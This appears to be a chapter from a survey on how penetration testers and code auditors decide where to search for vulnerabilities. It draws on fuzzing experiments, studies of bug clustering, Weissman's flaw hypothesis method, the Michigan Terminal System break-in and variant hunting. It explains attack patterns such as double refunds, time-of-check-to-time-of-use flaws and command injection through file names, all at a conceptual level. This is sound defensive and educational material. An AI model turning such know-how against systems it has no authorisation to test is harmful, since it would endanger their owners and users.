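A single program can contain several targets. A web browser, for example, has separate ones for playing video, running JavaScript and encrypting connections. The formula for choosing among targets uses the likelihood of success (L), the value of success (V), and the time (T) and level of skill (S) the work needs. It is more a reminder of what to consider than a measurement, because nobody knows L before the search begins.

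Nosco and colleagues compared two strategies. In a depth-first search, the whole team studies a few important targets for a long time. In a breadth-first search, less experienced members do the minimum needed to start an automated test on each of many targets, give up quickly when they get stuck, and leave notes for more experienced colleagues. While a test runs, people work on something else.

Twelve volunteers from US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations organization, took part in two teams of six. Many were beginners. Eight of the fifteen people who applied had less than a year's hacking experience. The teams attacked a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. For the deep search, they worked only on its remote-login program and web server. For the broad search, they could choose from about 1,000 other software packages. Each team spent four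 days on one strategy and then four days on the other.

They mainly produced fuzzing harnesses, small programs that pass a fuzzer's altered inputs to the code under test. Nosco and colleagues ran each harness three times, for 24 hours each time, and used a tool to remove duplicate bugs.

| Team and week | Strategy | Harnesses | Distinct bugs in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, week 1 | Deep | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
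| Team A, week 2 | Broad | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, week 1 | Broad | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, week 2 | Deep | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

On average, the broad search produced about eleven times as many bugs. The teams built about five times as many harnesses, and each found roughly twice as many bugs. Only the broad search found flaws that let a program write outside its assigned memory, which are often serious. Participants felt less frustrated and less doubtful during the broad search, though they felt less like part of a team.

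The comparison was uneven by design, since one side had two targets and the other had a thousand. Nosco and colleagues admit this, and also that the two targets were harder than the average package. They reply that this is their point, because real systems offer many targets and the most obvious one is rarely the easiest place to find a bug. That is a fair answer if the goal is to find as many bugs as possible. But they chose the login program and the web server because both accept network connections by default, and a client might reasonably care more about one flaw there than about ten in packages that few people install.

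The statistics are also weaker than they look. Nosco and colleagues required a p-value below 0.020. The three separate comparisons gave 0.032 to 0.038, and only the combined data met the requirement, at 0.002. The tests compared repeated runs of the fuzzer, with three runs for each team and strategy. That was too few for a separate comparison to pass, even with a completely one-sided result. The combined result makes it unlikely that the difference came from chance variation between fuzzer runs, but it tells us little about how other people would do because there were only two teams.

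The two team leaders were also investigators on the project and favored the broad strategy, though they tried not to let this affect their guidance. Nosco and colleagues did not score the severity of the bugs or know how many each target contained. The experiment also did not test expert judgement about where to look, because the list of 1,000 packages was in no particular order and participants tended to work through it from top to bottom.

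A deep search can pay off for people with more skill and time. Nosco and colleagues mention researchers from Google's Project Zero, who found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year using tools they built themselves. Nosco and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence about how to organize a mixed team with a fuzzer and a deadline than about how an expert auditor should spend six months.

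### Do bugs cluster where experts expect them?

Because of survivorship bias, experts' successes are not evidence that the places they ignore are safe. Happe and Cito add that after someone finds a vulnerability in one area, people look harder there and often find several more. The rule of searching where bugs were found before could therefore seem to work even if the area was no worse than any other.

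Public records have the same problem. Christey and Martin, who both maintained large vulnerability databases, describe in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) how a single researcher with a simple method caused a spike in records of one type of flaw in August 2008. Anyone who saw only the totals might have thought that programmers had suddenly started making that mistake.

The available studies test rules for choosing where to look against records of flaws that people happened to find. They can show whether a rule would have led a tester to those flaws, but not how many flaws remain elsewhere. The cleanest test would be to have equally skilled people search randomly chosen parts of a program for equal lengths of time.

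Neuhaus and colleagues reject the belief that components with past vulnerabilities will probably have more. They argue that if it were true, more of Mozilla's components would have appeared in several security advisories than in only one. In Mozilla's records up to January 2007, 292 components appeared in only one advisory and 132 in two or more. But a component can be unlikely to have a second vulnerability and still be much riskier than one with no past vulnerabilities.

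Their follow-up data suggest this was the case. By late July 2007, Mozilla had made security fixes to 149 components, of which 81 had needed one before. Those 81 were 19 percent of the 424 components with a past vulnerability, while only about 0.7 percent of the roughly 10,000 others needed a fix. Components with a past vulnerability were therefore almost thirty times as likely to need a new fix. Some of this difference may be due to extra attention or to the size of the components. A tester who looked only at components with a past vulnerability would also have missed the other 68 that needed fixes.

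**Risky features.** Neuhaus and colleagues also found that vulnerable components tended to use the same parts of the program. Of the 14 components that used one file for handling page content, 13 had needed security fixes. Only 4 percent of all components were vulnerable, and a predictor based on these connections identified about half of those. About two thirds of its warnings were correct. The four components with the most security advisories all dealt with scripts, the small programs that websites run in a visitor's browser.

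Neuhaus and colleagues think some tasks are riskier than others, whichever component performs them. This fits experts' suspicion of file uploads and XML, although the risky tasks may differ between projects. According to *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a few types of flaw account for a large share of vulnerabilities in PHP and JavaScript packages, while those in Go and Rust packages are spread more evenly across types. A tester who switches languages may therefore have to learn new cues.

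Even a useful cue can miss most vulnerabilities. *Unsafe and Unused?* (2026) examines utility files, which collect miscellaneous helper functions, in seven open-source projects. In five of them, the odds of a vulnerability were at least 2.75 times as high in utility files as in other files. Yet only 98 of the 3,344 vulnerabilities affected utility files, so an auditor who read only those files would have missed 97 percent.

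**New and old code.** In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how long 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects existed before someone fixed them. They argue that how hard people search affects these lifetimes less than it affects raw vulnerability counts. The average lifetime was about four years overall, and project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to seven in the encryption library OpenSSL.

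The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so about the same fraction of the remaining flaws disappears each year. If the average lifetime is λ years, the fraction left after t years is e<sup>−t/λ</sup>. Google (2024) used this to compare five-year-old code with new code. With the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, new code should have 3.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as the older code. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, which is closer to that of Google's own projects, the factor is e<sup>5/2.5</sup>, or about 7.4.

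New code does not necessarily have more flaws when written than older code did. For the *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub ran the same static-analysis tool on five years of changes to several thousand popular projects. A line written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. Applying the same checks to all the code avoids the bias of human searchers, but the tool's warnings are only possible flaws. If the result is right, old code is safer mainly because people have already found and removed many of its flaws.

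This supports starting with recent changes, at least in projects that people examine regularly. It is weaker evidence about neglected code, because a flaw that nobody has found has no recorded lifetime. Old code can also contain more flaws in total. If a program has ten times as much five-year-old code as new code, and the new code has 3.4 times as many flaws per line, the old code still contains about three quarters of the flaws.

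**Little-tested code.** Untested code seems likely to contain more flaws, but tested code is still worth examining. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the introduction of fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities, and Google notes that people still find vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would have missed the shop's invoice flaw, however long it ran.

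## Recovering the developer's assumptions and looking for broken invariants

To notice the shop's invoice flaw, a tester has to know what should have happened, because the program runs exactly as its developers wrote it. The developers may have assumed that customers would open only the invoices listed on their own account pages, but nothing in the system guaranteed this. Many vulnerabilities exist because a developer relied on something that the system does not guarantee and that an attacker can make untrue.

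In *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, the penetration tester Weissman (1995) describes an old system that kept the password a user typed right next to the correct password, so that it could compare the two quickly. Its developers had not limited how much a user could type. Someone who typed a password of the maximum length twice in a row filled the first space and overwrote the correct password with a copy of their own.

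The developers of TENEX, an operating system of the same period, made the subtler assumption that a failed login would reveal only that the password was wrong. TENEX compared passwords one character at a time, and users could position a guess so that it crossed from one page of memory to the next. If the characters on the first page were right, the comparison continued onto the second page and could cause a page fault, which happens when a program needs a page that isn't loaded. The user could therefore confirm the first character, then the second, and so on. For an eight-letter password, this reduced the maximum number of guesses from 26<sup>8</sup>, about 209 billion, to 8 × 26, or 208.

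An ordinary test of the TENEX login would have found nothing wrong, because the login accepted correct passwords and rejected incorrect ones. But it broke the invariant that only someone who already knows a password can log in with it. Testers need to think about both the assumption and the invariant, because a doubtful assumption suggests what to try and the invariant lets them judge whether the result does any harm.

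### A worked example: two refunds of 60

Suppose the online shop lets customers return goods for a refund. A customer pays 100 euros for an order, and the shop records the payment. Whenever the customer requests a refund, the program checks that the amount is at most 100 euros and then pays it.

| Event | Check | Outcome | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of 100 | – | Recorded | 0 |
| First refund of 60 | 60 ≤ 100 | Paid | 60 |
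| Second refund of 60 | 60 ≤ 100 | Paid | 120 |

A tester might read this check in the source code, or infer it when the shop refuses a refund of 101. They then ask when the check would be enough. It would be enough if each order could have only one refund, so the developers probably assumed this. That assumption may once have been correct, if the shop originally refunded only whole orders and began to accept returns of single items later.

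The invariant is that the refunds for an order never add up to more than the payment. The tester hypothesizes that a customer can break it by requesting two refunds that are each smaller than the payment. To test this, they place an order for 100 euros from a test account, request a refund of 60 euros twice, and check whether the money goes out both times.

In symbols, let P be the payment, R the total refunded so far and a the new refund. The invariant is R ≤ P. A safe check has to ensure that R + a ≤ P, but the shop only checks that a ≤ P. With P = 100, R = 60 and a = 60, the check passes and the total refunded rises to 120, which breaks the invariant. If the developers change the check to a ≤ P − R, the new total can't exceed P.

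Even the corrected check depends on the assumption that R stays the same between the check and the payment. If a customer sends two requests for 60 at the same moment, the program might check both while R is still 0. Both would pass, and the shop would again pay out 120.

The tester also has to make sure that the invariant covers the money customers receive, not the total in the shop's database. Suppose the shop accepts a refund of −50, which the payment provider ignores but the shop still adds to its records. R is now −50, so a refund of 150 passes the corrected check. The recorded total is then 100 and the invariant appears to hold, but the shop has paid out 150 euros.

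The hypothesis could also be wrong. The payment provider may refuse to return more than the customer paid, in which case the second refund fails even though the shop's own check is inadequate. As with the function id_alloc, a check elsewhere would make the flaw harmless. But if the shop also offers refunds as store credit, those don't go through the provider, so the tester should try them separately.

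### The flaw hypothesis method

Testers have worked from explicit hypotheses for about fifty years. In *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974) called the methods of their time "quite primitive" because testers mainly searched source material by hand. By then, System Development Corporation, a company that tested its clients' operating systems, had begun to organize this work into the flaw hypothesis methodology. Clark Weissman described it in 1973 and Richard Linde in 1975. Weissman's later handbook for the US Navy explains it in the most detail.

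Penetration testers look for things a system can do that no specification mentions, whereas ordinary testers check that it does what its specification describes. Because nobody has written a specification for the flaws, penetration testers write down guesses about what the system might let an attacker do and use those as their specification.

Weissman bases the search on mathematical induction, which the refund example also used. If a system starts in a secure state, can change only through a fixed set of operations, and each operation preserves security, then every state it can reach is secure. A tester tries to break one of these conditions. If the initial list of permissions has a wrong entry, the system doesn't start in a secure state. Planted malicious code adds an operation to the set. The shop's refund function is in the set but doesn't preserve the invariant.

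**Generating hypotheses.** The team first studies the design, then brainstorms ways to attack the system, and holds more brainstorming sessions as the work continues. Members write each suspicion on its own sheet. Weissman lists ten sources of hypotheses that he found productive.

| Source of hypotheses | Example of what a tester might look for |
|---|---|
| Past flaws in similar systems | A published attack that might work here too |
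| Unclear design | Permissions whose storage place nobody can explain |
| Ways around a central control | A route to the data that bypasses the password check |
| Incomplete interfaces and shared memory | System data stored where users can change it |
| Deviations from the security policy | A buffer that the access rules do not cover |
| Initial conditions and assumptions | Permissions that differ from those the designers expected |
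| Anomalies | The effect of a nine-character name where the limit is eight |
| Operating practices | Training accounts still active after installation |
| Development environment | Debugging code left in the finished product |
| Implementation errors | A condition for which the programmer wrote no code |

Assumptions have their own row, but they also affect several others. For example, a programmer who leaves out a condition often believes that an earlier check has already ruled it out. Weissman notes that designers make many assumptions and document few of them. He also considers interfaces a rich source of flaws, because managers seldom make anyone responsible for the connection between two parts. Developers on each side can then easily assume that the other side checks the data.

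Weissman found plain coding errors a less promising place to search, since "there is no logic to them" and many are typing mistakes. A tester can't find a typing mistake by working out what the developer believed, because the developer believed they had typed something else.

The team ranks its hypotheses about possible flaws by likelihood, potential damage and the effort needed to check them. Members then divide the list by expertise. They settle most questions by studying the code and documents, and save live tests mainly for cases that are complicated or depend on timing. One person can assess 10 to 20 hypotheses a month.

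**Generalizing.** When the team confirms a flaw, it looks for a wider cause. Testers of an IBM operating system traced one simple coding error to a macro, which is code that a tool copies into a program wherever programmers use it. The error was therefore in every copy. UC Davis (2025) teaches that a penetration study's value comes from its documentation and conclusions, including whether flaws are endemic, and not from whether the break-in succeeds.

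**Eliminating flaws.** Finally, the testers recommend repairs, or outside protections for flaws the owner can't practically repair. UC Davis marks this step as optional, because testers usually leave repairs to others.

Most hypotheses turn out to be wrong or never get checked. In Weissman's experience, four people who spend six months on a weakly protected system will write about 1,000 hypotheses, assess 400 of them and confirm 50 to 100. These are rough figures for the operating systems of his time, so they are a poor guide for modern web testers. They do suggest that the method can be productive even when most guesses are wrong.

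Computer-security courses still teach the method. UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) covers the same sequence of analysis, hypothesis, test and generalization. It suggests that students look for inconsistencies in a system's interfaces and compare the system with others that had flaws, both of which are also in Weissman's list.

### How students broke an operating system

*A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, 1980) describes a graduate class that tried the method on the University of Michigan's main operating system, which had about 25,000 user accounts. The twelve students had used the system and taken a course in operating-system design, but had no formal experience of breaking into computers. The university's computing center gave them its documentation and code listings, and its staff explained the parts of the system that they were responsible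 for.

The students soon found a flaw in how the system handled requests from users' programs. Each job had a protected memory area, the system segment, which held the user's identity, privileges and accounting data. A user's program couldn't write there, but some of the system's own routines could. One of these routines read a line from a file and returned several results, including the line's number and its length. The user's program supplied a list of memory addresses where the routine would put these results.

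Before it read the line, the routine checked that every address on the list was in the user's own memory. This would have been enough if the addresses had stayed the same afterwards. But the list was itself in the user's memory, so one of its entries could point to another. The students used this in four steps:

1. They set the address for the line number so that it pointed to the list entry containing the address for the line length.
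2. The routine checked both addresses, found that they were in the user's memory, and continued.
3. The routine wrote the line number over the second address. The students had chosen a line number equal to an address in the system segment.
4. The routine wrote the line length to this new address. The students had also chosen the length, so they controlled what went into the protected area.

The invariant was that a user's request must never change the system segment without authorization. The developers had checked it at the wrong time, just as the shop's program does when it approves two simultaneous refunds before recording either. Weissman calls this type of flaw time-of-check-to-time-of-use. It also overlaps with two categories in a 1976 US National Bureau of Standards report on operating systems: inadequate checking of the values that users supply, and unintended sharing of data between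 users and the system.

At first the students did not realize how serious their discovery was. They later worked out that changing a single bit in the system segment would turn off the software protection and let a user take over the whole machine. They began to map which protections depended on which others. This let them ignore large parts of the code. For example, they did not closely study the code for input and output devices, because an attacker could misuse it only after gaining control of the system segment.

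The map also led them to stop asking what else an attacker could do with the system segment and to search for other ways to reach it. They found the same address flaw in several routines, as well as cases where the system had stored its own data in memory that users could change. None of their direct attacks on the file system worked.

Hebbard and colleagues concluded that a thorough understanding of the system was "far more useful than attempts at exhaustive studies of code". This is the students' judgement of their own project, as the class did not compare the two approaches. They found flaws at an increasing rate until the course ended, which could reflect better understanding, more practice, or both. They also had the developers' help, whereas many outside testers have to work out the design alone.

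### Looking for assumptions in source code

Code auditors can read the checks that a penetration tester has to infer, but they must still decide how to move through the code. *The Art of Software Security Assessment* (2006), an auditing textbook by Mark Dowd, John McDonald and Justin Schuh, divides strategies for this into three groups.

| Strategy | What the auditor does | How it might go with the refund flaw |
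|---|---|---|
| Code comprehension | Reads code to understand it, for example by following an attacker's input through the program | Follows the refund amount and reaches a check that looks sensible |
| Candidate points | Lists places that might be dangerous, then works out whether an attacker can exploit them | Lists every function that pays out money and examines what happens before each payment |
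| Design generalization | Works out what a part of the program is for and compares the code with that purpose | Decides that a refund should only return money the shop still holds, then looks for code that ensures this |

An auditor could find the refund flaw with any of these strategies, but the first two make it easy to miss. Someone tracing the amount to see whether the program validates it can correctly conclude that it does. Someone looking for familiar dangerous functions may not consider an ordinary payment dangerous. Design generalization requires the auditor to consider what the order's whole history should look like, which makes a missing running total easier to notice.

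Design generalization is slower to start than a search for dangerous functions, which can begin right away, because the auditor needs to understand a lot of the program before judging its design. The auditor may also misunderstand what the program is for. An auditor with a fixed budget will probably combine the strategies, for example by following inputs until they understand a part of the program well enough to say what it should guarantee.

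A written specification makes this easier but doesn't answer every question. If the shop's specification says that "a refund must not exceed the payment", the developer has followed one reasonable reading of it. The auditor can find the flaw by asking what that rule means for an order with several refunds. Dowd, McDonald and Schuh advise auditors to look at such gray areas, where the specification leaves the program's intended behavior unclear.

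### When nobody has written the intentions down

Outsiders often have no specification. One white-hat hacker in Votipka's 2018 interview study imagined the specification the developers had worked from, wrote his own version of the program, and compared its machine code with the original's.

The competitors in Burk and colleagues' contest wanted an exact match, but a vulnerability hunter is more interested in the differences. If his version contains a check that the original lacks, the developers may have relied on something that he did not. The difference could also come from the compiler or from a requirement he didn't think of. Writing a second version takes so much work that it probably makes sense only for a small part of a program.

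Penetration testers more often have to reconstruct the rules about who may do what. For authorization tests, which take up most of a web tester's effort, they ask the client for at least one account in each user group. They then take a request that works for one user and try it from another user's account, or with another user's data.

To interpret the result, a tester needs to know the access rules. Happe and Cito found that when the client has no documentation, testers build an approximate model of the rules by probing the system and drawing on experience. Suppose a warehouse account at the online shop can't open customers' invoices, payment details or messages, but can open their refund history. The tester might infer that warehouse staff should not see financial records and that the refund page is missing a check, but the staff may need the page to process returned goods.

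A model built this way can include the flaw the tester is looking for as if it were a rule. If every support agent can see every customer's full bank details, the access looks intended because it is consistent, and a tester who relied only on probing would add it to the model and move on. Testers also need an outside standard, such as knowledge of what support agents do or how other shops handle bank details. Weissman's teams faced the same problem in the early years, when they often had to define a system's security policy during their attack sessions.

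Authorization tests probably take time partly because there are many combinations to check, though Happe and Cito do not break down that time. If the shop has four kinds of account and 50 operations, the tester has 200 pairs to consider. The tester also needs two accounts of the same kind to check whether one customer can reach another's data. Each case may have a different correct answer.

An application's response to a test can also be ambiguous. In Happe and Cito's example, a tester expects a refusal but receives data that might or might not belong to the current user. The tester can ask the client, but interviewees considered this slow and tried to avoid it.

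Flaws that involve several steps are harder still. Interviewees complained that the documentation for an API, the interface through which programs send requests to each other, usually describes one operation at a time. Testers have to work out the order of operations and which results to pass from one to the next, whereas on an ordinary website they can copy the order from recorded traffic. The refund flaw appears only when a payment is refunded twice, so a tester who tries each operation once will miss it.

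### Writing invariants for a fuzzer

Once someone has stated an invariant precisely, a computer can search for a way to break it. Smart-contract auditors do this with property-based fuzzers such as Echidna, an open-source tool from Trail of Bits. The auditor writes the invariant as a short piece of code, and the fuzzer makes many sequences of calls to the contract, checking after each one whether the invariant still holds.

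If the shop's refund system were a smart contract, the auditor could write a function that returns "true" as long as total refunds are no greater than the payment. The fuzzer would try refunds of various amounts in various orders. If it chose whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random, any two refunds would have a 50.5 percent chance of adding up to more than 100, so it would find the flaw almost immediately. It could then show the auditor the exact sequence of calls that caused the failure.

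The fuzzer has to keep the contract's records between calls, because if it started with a fresh order each time, it would never refund the same order twice.

With this technique, the auditor decides what must be true and can leave the search for a counterexample to a fuzzer. The auditor still has to get the invariant right. If the auditor wrote it in terms of the recorded refund total, the fuzzer might make the refund of −50 and then the refund of 150 without reporting a failure. The fuzzer also can't test an invariant that nobody wrote, so if the auditor thinks about refunds but forgets discount codes, the rules for discount codes go untested however long the fuzzer runs.

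An invariant may still be broken even if a fuzzer finds no counterexample, because the fuzzer tries only some of the possible call sequences and a flaw might need ten specific calls in a row. Writing the invariant down is still useful, because other auditors can read it and disagree with it, and the developers can rerun the test after every change.

### Do experts reason this way, or describe it so afterwards?

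Almost any vulnerability is easy to explain as a false assumption once someone has found it. The developer of the invoice page may have assumed that customers would not change the web address, or may have planned to add a check and forgotten, and the flaw would be the same. An expert who attributes it to a false assumption describes the flaw accurately enough, but may have found it by changing numbers in web addresses out of habit.

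The interview evidence is mixed. In Votipka's 2018 study, only two of the ten in-house testers and six of the fifteen hackers linked their knowledge of a system to noticing mismatched assumptions. Yet 20 of the 25 described using intuition and knowledge of the system to recognize violated assumptions or the deeper problem behind a crash. The larger number combines two skills. Someone working out the cause of a crash already has evidence that something is wrong, while someone who doubts the refund check has only an idea. Neither number shows how many people start with an assumption and then look for a way to break it.

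A similar doubt applies to Happe and Cito's interviews. One tester described intuition as "some organ that tingles if an operation looks fishy". After asking follow-up questions, the researchers explained such intuition as the use of mental models, such as a model of the access rules or of the inputs a website accepts. Testers may use such models without noticing, but follow-up questions can also lead people to give a neater account than they would have given unprompted.

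The Michigan class is a rare case in which the order of discovery is known. The students found their most important flaw before they understood the control structure that made it important. Hebbard and colleagues write that they became familiar with this structure without deliberately trying to. The final explanation describes the structure first and then the flaw, so someone who read only that explanation could easily think the students had reasoned in that order.

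Weissman's sheets are the best evidence that people can reason forward from a hypothesis. His teams wrote down their suspicions before checking them, and most of those they checked turned out to be wrong, so the sheets can't just be explanations of successful attacks. But the method required testers to write them, so they show that teams can find flaws this way, not that experts do so unprompted. Weissman also doesn't report how many flaws came from each of his ten sources, so his figures don't show how many came from thinking about assumptions.

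Recognition and explicit reasoning may well work together. A tester sees a refund form, remembers a similar flaw elsewhere and feels suspicious, then states the developer's assumption to decide what to try. The reverse engineer who investigated id_alloc worked roughly like this when he turned a suspected memory error into a precise question about the function's routes.

If so, advice to "look for false assumptions" is less useful to a beginner than it sounds. A beginner could list dozens of assumptions behind the refund page, such as that the currency stays the same, that the order exists, that the customer has only one account, and that the clock is right. Most will be true, or harmless if false. An experienced tester would probably pick out the assumption of a single refund much sooner, perhaps because they had seen other systems in which a developer checked each payment but not the total.

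## Memory, checklists and records of past bugs

Experienced testers can often tell which of a program's assumptions to doubt because they have seen similar ones fail. In Votipka's 2018 interview study, 20 of the 25 participants kept a mental or written list of vulnerabilities they had come across. Knowing about past bugs can help a tester in four ways.

| Form | What the tester starts with | Example at the online shop |
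|---|---|---|
| Remembered patterns | Bugs they have found or read about | Recalls another shop's refund flaw and tries two partial refunds |
| Published checklists | A general list of things to test | Checks on every page whether one customer can open another's records |
| Databases of known vulnerabilities | Specific flaws in specific versions of a product | Learns that the shop's photo software is an old version with a recorded flaw |
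| Variant hunting | One fixed bug and its cause | Looks for other pages that lack the check the developers added to the invoice page |

A database entry names the product and describes the flaw, so it leaves the tester the least to work out. Using a remembered pattern takes the most thought, because the tester has to notice that a new program resembles an earlier one.

### Remembered patterns

Experts use beacons to recognize what code does and remembered bugs to guess what might be wrong with it. One of Happe and Cito's interviewees said, "I search for vulnerabilities that I have seen and exploited before". Another often came across systems they knew from capture-the-flag contests, so they already knew how to attack them.

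All fifteen hackers in Votipka's 2018 study learned from other people's vulnerability reports. Happe and Cito's interviewees followed security news mainly on Twitter. They considered contest write-ups an efficient way to study a vulnerability because each contest task focuses on one, though specialists in areas such as industrial equipment found the contests shallow. One tester built a map of topics during everyday reading and consulted it during assignments.

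H1H, a hacker in Votipka's study, spent a summer looking for vulnerabilities without success, then read reports about bugs in similar programs and succeeded in about a month. The reports may well explain the success, but H1H also had a summer's practice by then and might have succeeded soon anyway. Hackers who read many reports and still find nothing are also less likely to describe the experience in an interview.

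### Published checklists

Checklists remind testers of checks they might otherwise miss. For example, a tester who has spent years on payment systems may forget to check how a shop resets passwords. Many testers use the free guides from OWASP, a non-profit organization for software security. All of Happe and Cito's interviewees who tested internet-connected devices used industry standards and checklists, including OWASP's guides to such devices and to firmware, the software built into them.

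All interviewees who described web penetration tests combined a checklist or standard with exploration guided by intuition. The order varied, but they often let automated checks run while they explored. One tester had built a chain of automated steps, and corrected each step's result by hand before the next step used it. That tester also added pages found by browsing the site manually. Two interviewees called penetration tests "catalog-based" because their narrow scope allows a structured approach.

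A checklist still leaves much of the judgement to the tester. An item such as "Check that users can open only their own records" is a useful reminder, but the tester has to work out the access rules. Testers may also ignore parts of the guidance. Happe and Cito cite earlier research by van den Hout, who found that only one of the penetration-testing methods he reviewed was widely used, and that testers disregarded its advice to work in a structured way.

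It is also hard to know when to remove an old item from a checklist. Happe and Cito's web testers rarely saw injection flaws any more, but *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that they were common among the flaws attackers exploited in companies' web-facing appliances in 2025. An injection test that is usually a waste of time on a modern online shop could still succeed against the login page of a company's firewall.

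### Databases of known vulnerabilities

The US National Vulnerability Database describes publicly known flaws and lists the software versions they affect. Many commercial and open-source security tools depend on it, but Guo and He (2026) point out in *Accurate Identification of the Vulnerability-Introducing Commit based on Differential Analysis* that its information is not reliable. If an entry lists the wrong versions, a scanner that uses it can raise a false alarm or miss a real flaw.

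The tester also has to know which software the target runs. Happe and Cito's interviewees checked their tools' guesses about this and discarded the implausible ones. They commonly ran several tools on the same problem because each missed different things, then merged the results by hand.

A known flaw can stay useful to attackers even after it is fixed. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) describes a flaw in the software that controls ARM's Mali graphics chips, which many Android phones use. A researcher reported it to Android's security team in July 2022, and ARM released a fix in October. In November, Google found attackers using the flaw. Android did not include the fix until April 2023, so for six months attackers could study the published fix and use the flaw on phones without it. Beer (2022) found that other Mali flaws still affected phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and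 Oppo after ARM had fixed them.

### Hunting for variants step by step

A variant hunter takes one fixed bug, works out its cause and looks for that cause elsewhere. Google recommends four steps after defenders catch attackers using a previously unknown flaw. Several cases collected by Stone (2022), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, show what can go wrong when developers skip a step.

1. **Find the root cause.** The way an attacker used a flaw may be only one of several ways to use it. In win32k, a part of Windows, developers blocked the sequence of steps in the known attack but left the underlying mistake in place.
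2. **Look for the same mistake elsewhere.** A flaw that attackers exploited in Google's Pixel phones was the same bug that had appeared in a different part of Linux, the system on which Android is based.
3. **Look for other routes to the mistake.** In the win32k case, attackers found another path through the code and triggered the original flaw again.
4. **Compare the fix with the root cause.** A component of Apple's iOS accepted a size that could make it write past the end of a block of memory. The fix set a maximum for that size but no minimum, and attackers exploited what remained. The shop's program makes a similar mistake when it rejects refunds that are too large but accepts one of −50.

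Old fixes are also worth checking, because later changes can undo even a complete one. In another article, Stone (2022) describes a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers fully fixed in 2013. They reintroduced it three years later while reorganizing the code and did not fix it again until January 2022, by which time attackers were using it.

Searching for the same mistake can be partly automated. In *Every CVE Unlocks Another One*, the blogger shmulc takes the root cause from a public advisory and writes a rule for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for a given structure. The first rule matches the original mistake exactly. The blogger then loosens it step by step to catch variants, and has the coding agent Claude Code pick out from the many hits the few that resemble the original bug.

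At the online shop, the exact rule might match any function that loads an invoice by its number without comparing the invoice's owner with the customer. A looser rule that covers any kind of record would also find the delivery notes. But it would match the product pages too, which load records by number but are harmless because everyone is meant to see them. Each time the hunter loosens the rule, they can find less similar versions of the bug but have to sort through more harmless code.

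In Stone's account, variant analysis includes a search for matching code, a closer audit of the component that had the bug, and an attempt to find out why the fuzzers missed it. For instance, if a fuzzer never sent the shop a negative refund, a tester who adds negative refunds to its inputs may find flaws whose code looks nothing like the original bug's.

### How many exploited bugs are variants?

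Google's researchers count flaws that attackers used before a fix was available. In 2020, a quarter of these flaws were variants of publicly known bugs. The share was at least 9 of 18 in the first half of 2022 and 17 of 41, or 41 percent, for the whole year. Eight of those 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had been caught using in 2020 or 2021. Beer finds this unsurprising because attackers choose the easiest route.

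Google is unsure why the share rose but thinks there is probably more than one cause. Attackers may have used more variants, developers may have fixed bugs less thoroughly, and defenders may have become better at detecting variants and recognizing them as such.

Its definition is also broad enough to include the WebKit flaw, an old bug that had come back. Deciding which earlier bug a flaw descends from can take judgement. Stone matched the Pixel flaw with a bug elsewhere in Linux, while Google's later review matched it with an earlier flaw in the Mali software.

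These figures are a good reason for a software maker to search for variants after every serious report, but a tester can't use them to estimate how often such a search will succeed, because Google doesn't report how many searches found nothing. Suppose testers studied 1,000 fixed bugs and found 17 variants. Fewer than 2 percent of their searches would have succeeded, even if those 17 made up 41 percent of the flaws that attackers used that year.

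### Working back from a dangerous function

Most testers start from an input and follow it into the program. Four hackers in Votipka's 2018 study instead described looking first for a function that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled its input, then tracing the code back to see whether any outside input could reach it.

Suppose the shop's program shrinks customers' photographs by passing a command to the operating system. A hacker who works backward would search the code for every place that runs such a command and check where each part of the command comes from. If the command is always the same, an attacker can't change it and the hacker can move on. But if it includes the name of the uploaded file, a customer might be able to add a second command by writing it into the photograph's name.

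Testers learn from past bugs which functions are dangerous, and they can trace backward from each call to those functions to see whether an attacker's input reaches it. This is one way to examine what Dowd, McDonald and Schuh call candidate points in their auditing textbook. It can save a lot of reading when a program has thousands of inputs but runs only five system commands. It can still miss a flaw in how a program handles refunds, because an ordinary payment rarely looks dangerous.

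### Can a written catalog carry the skill?

If expertise were mostly a store of remembered bugs, experts could write the bugs down and beginners could use the list. Security firms already write this kind of guidance for AI coding agents, such as Trail of Bits' *Variant Analysis*, a "skill" made up of written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Two studies from late 2026 tested how much agents benefit from such guidance when looking for known flaws. An agent is an imperfect stand-in for a human beginner, but researchers can give it the same task with and without the guidance, which is difficult with a person who remembers the first attempt.

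*Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses* (Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog made from past bugs, starting with 178 real vulnerabilities in 30 programs. For each one, an AI agent reproduced the crash and explained its cause in writing, using the fix, the surrounding code and debugger output. One analyst, with help from an AI model, sorted 173 of these explanations into recurring patterns.

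The resulting 13 patterns cover 170 of the cases, and the five most common account for 65 percent. The last three patterns added came from the first 92 cases, and the remaining 81 cases required no new ones. So for this kind of program, at least, a short list can describe most of the mistakes.

One pattern is a missing check between two related values. The start of a TIFF image file specifies the type of color and the number of values stored for each pixel. One library that reads these files checked that each setting was valid by itself, but not that the two were consistent. An attacker could declare a full-color image, which needs at least three values per pixel, but specify only one value per pixel. For a row 1,000 pixels wide, the library would reserve space for 1,000 values and then write at least 3,000. An auditor who has learned this pattern can look for other related values that a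 program checks only separately.

Kawakoya and colleagues also made a guide to where flaws occur. They labeled the role of each file and function, and the type of data each function handles. A program then ranked functions by these labels and by two simple code patterns. One is a loop that steps through a block of memory without checking where it ends. The other is a routine that copies values from the start of a file and later uses them as lengths or positions.

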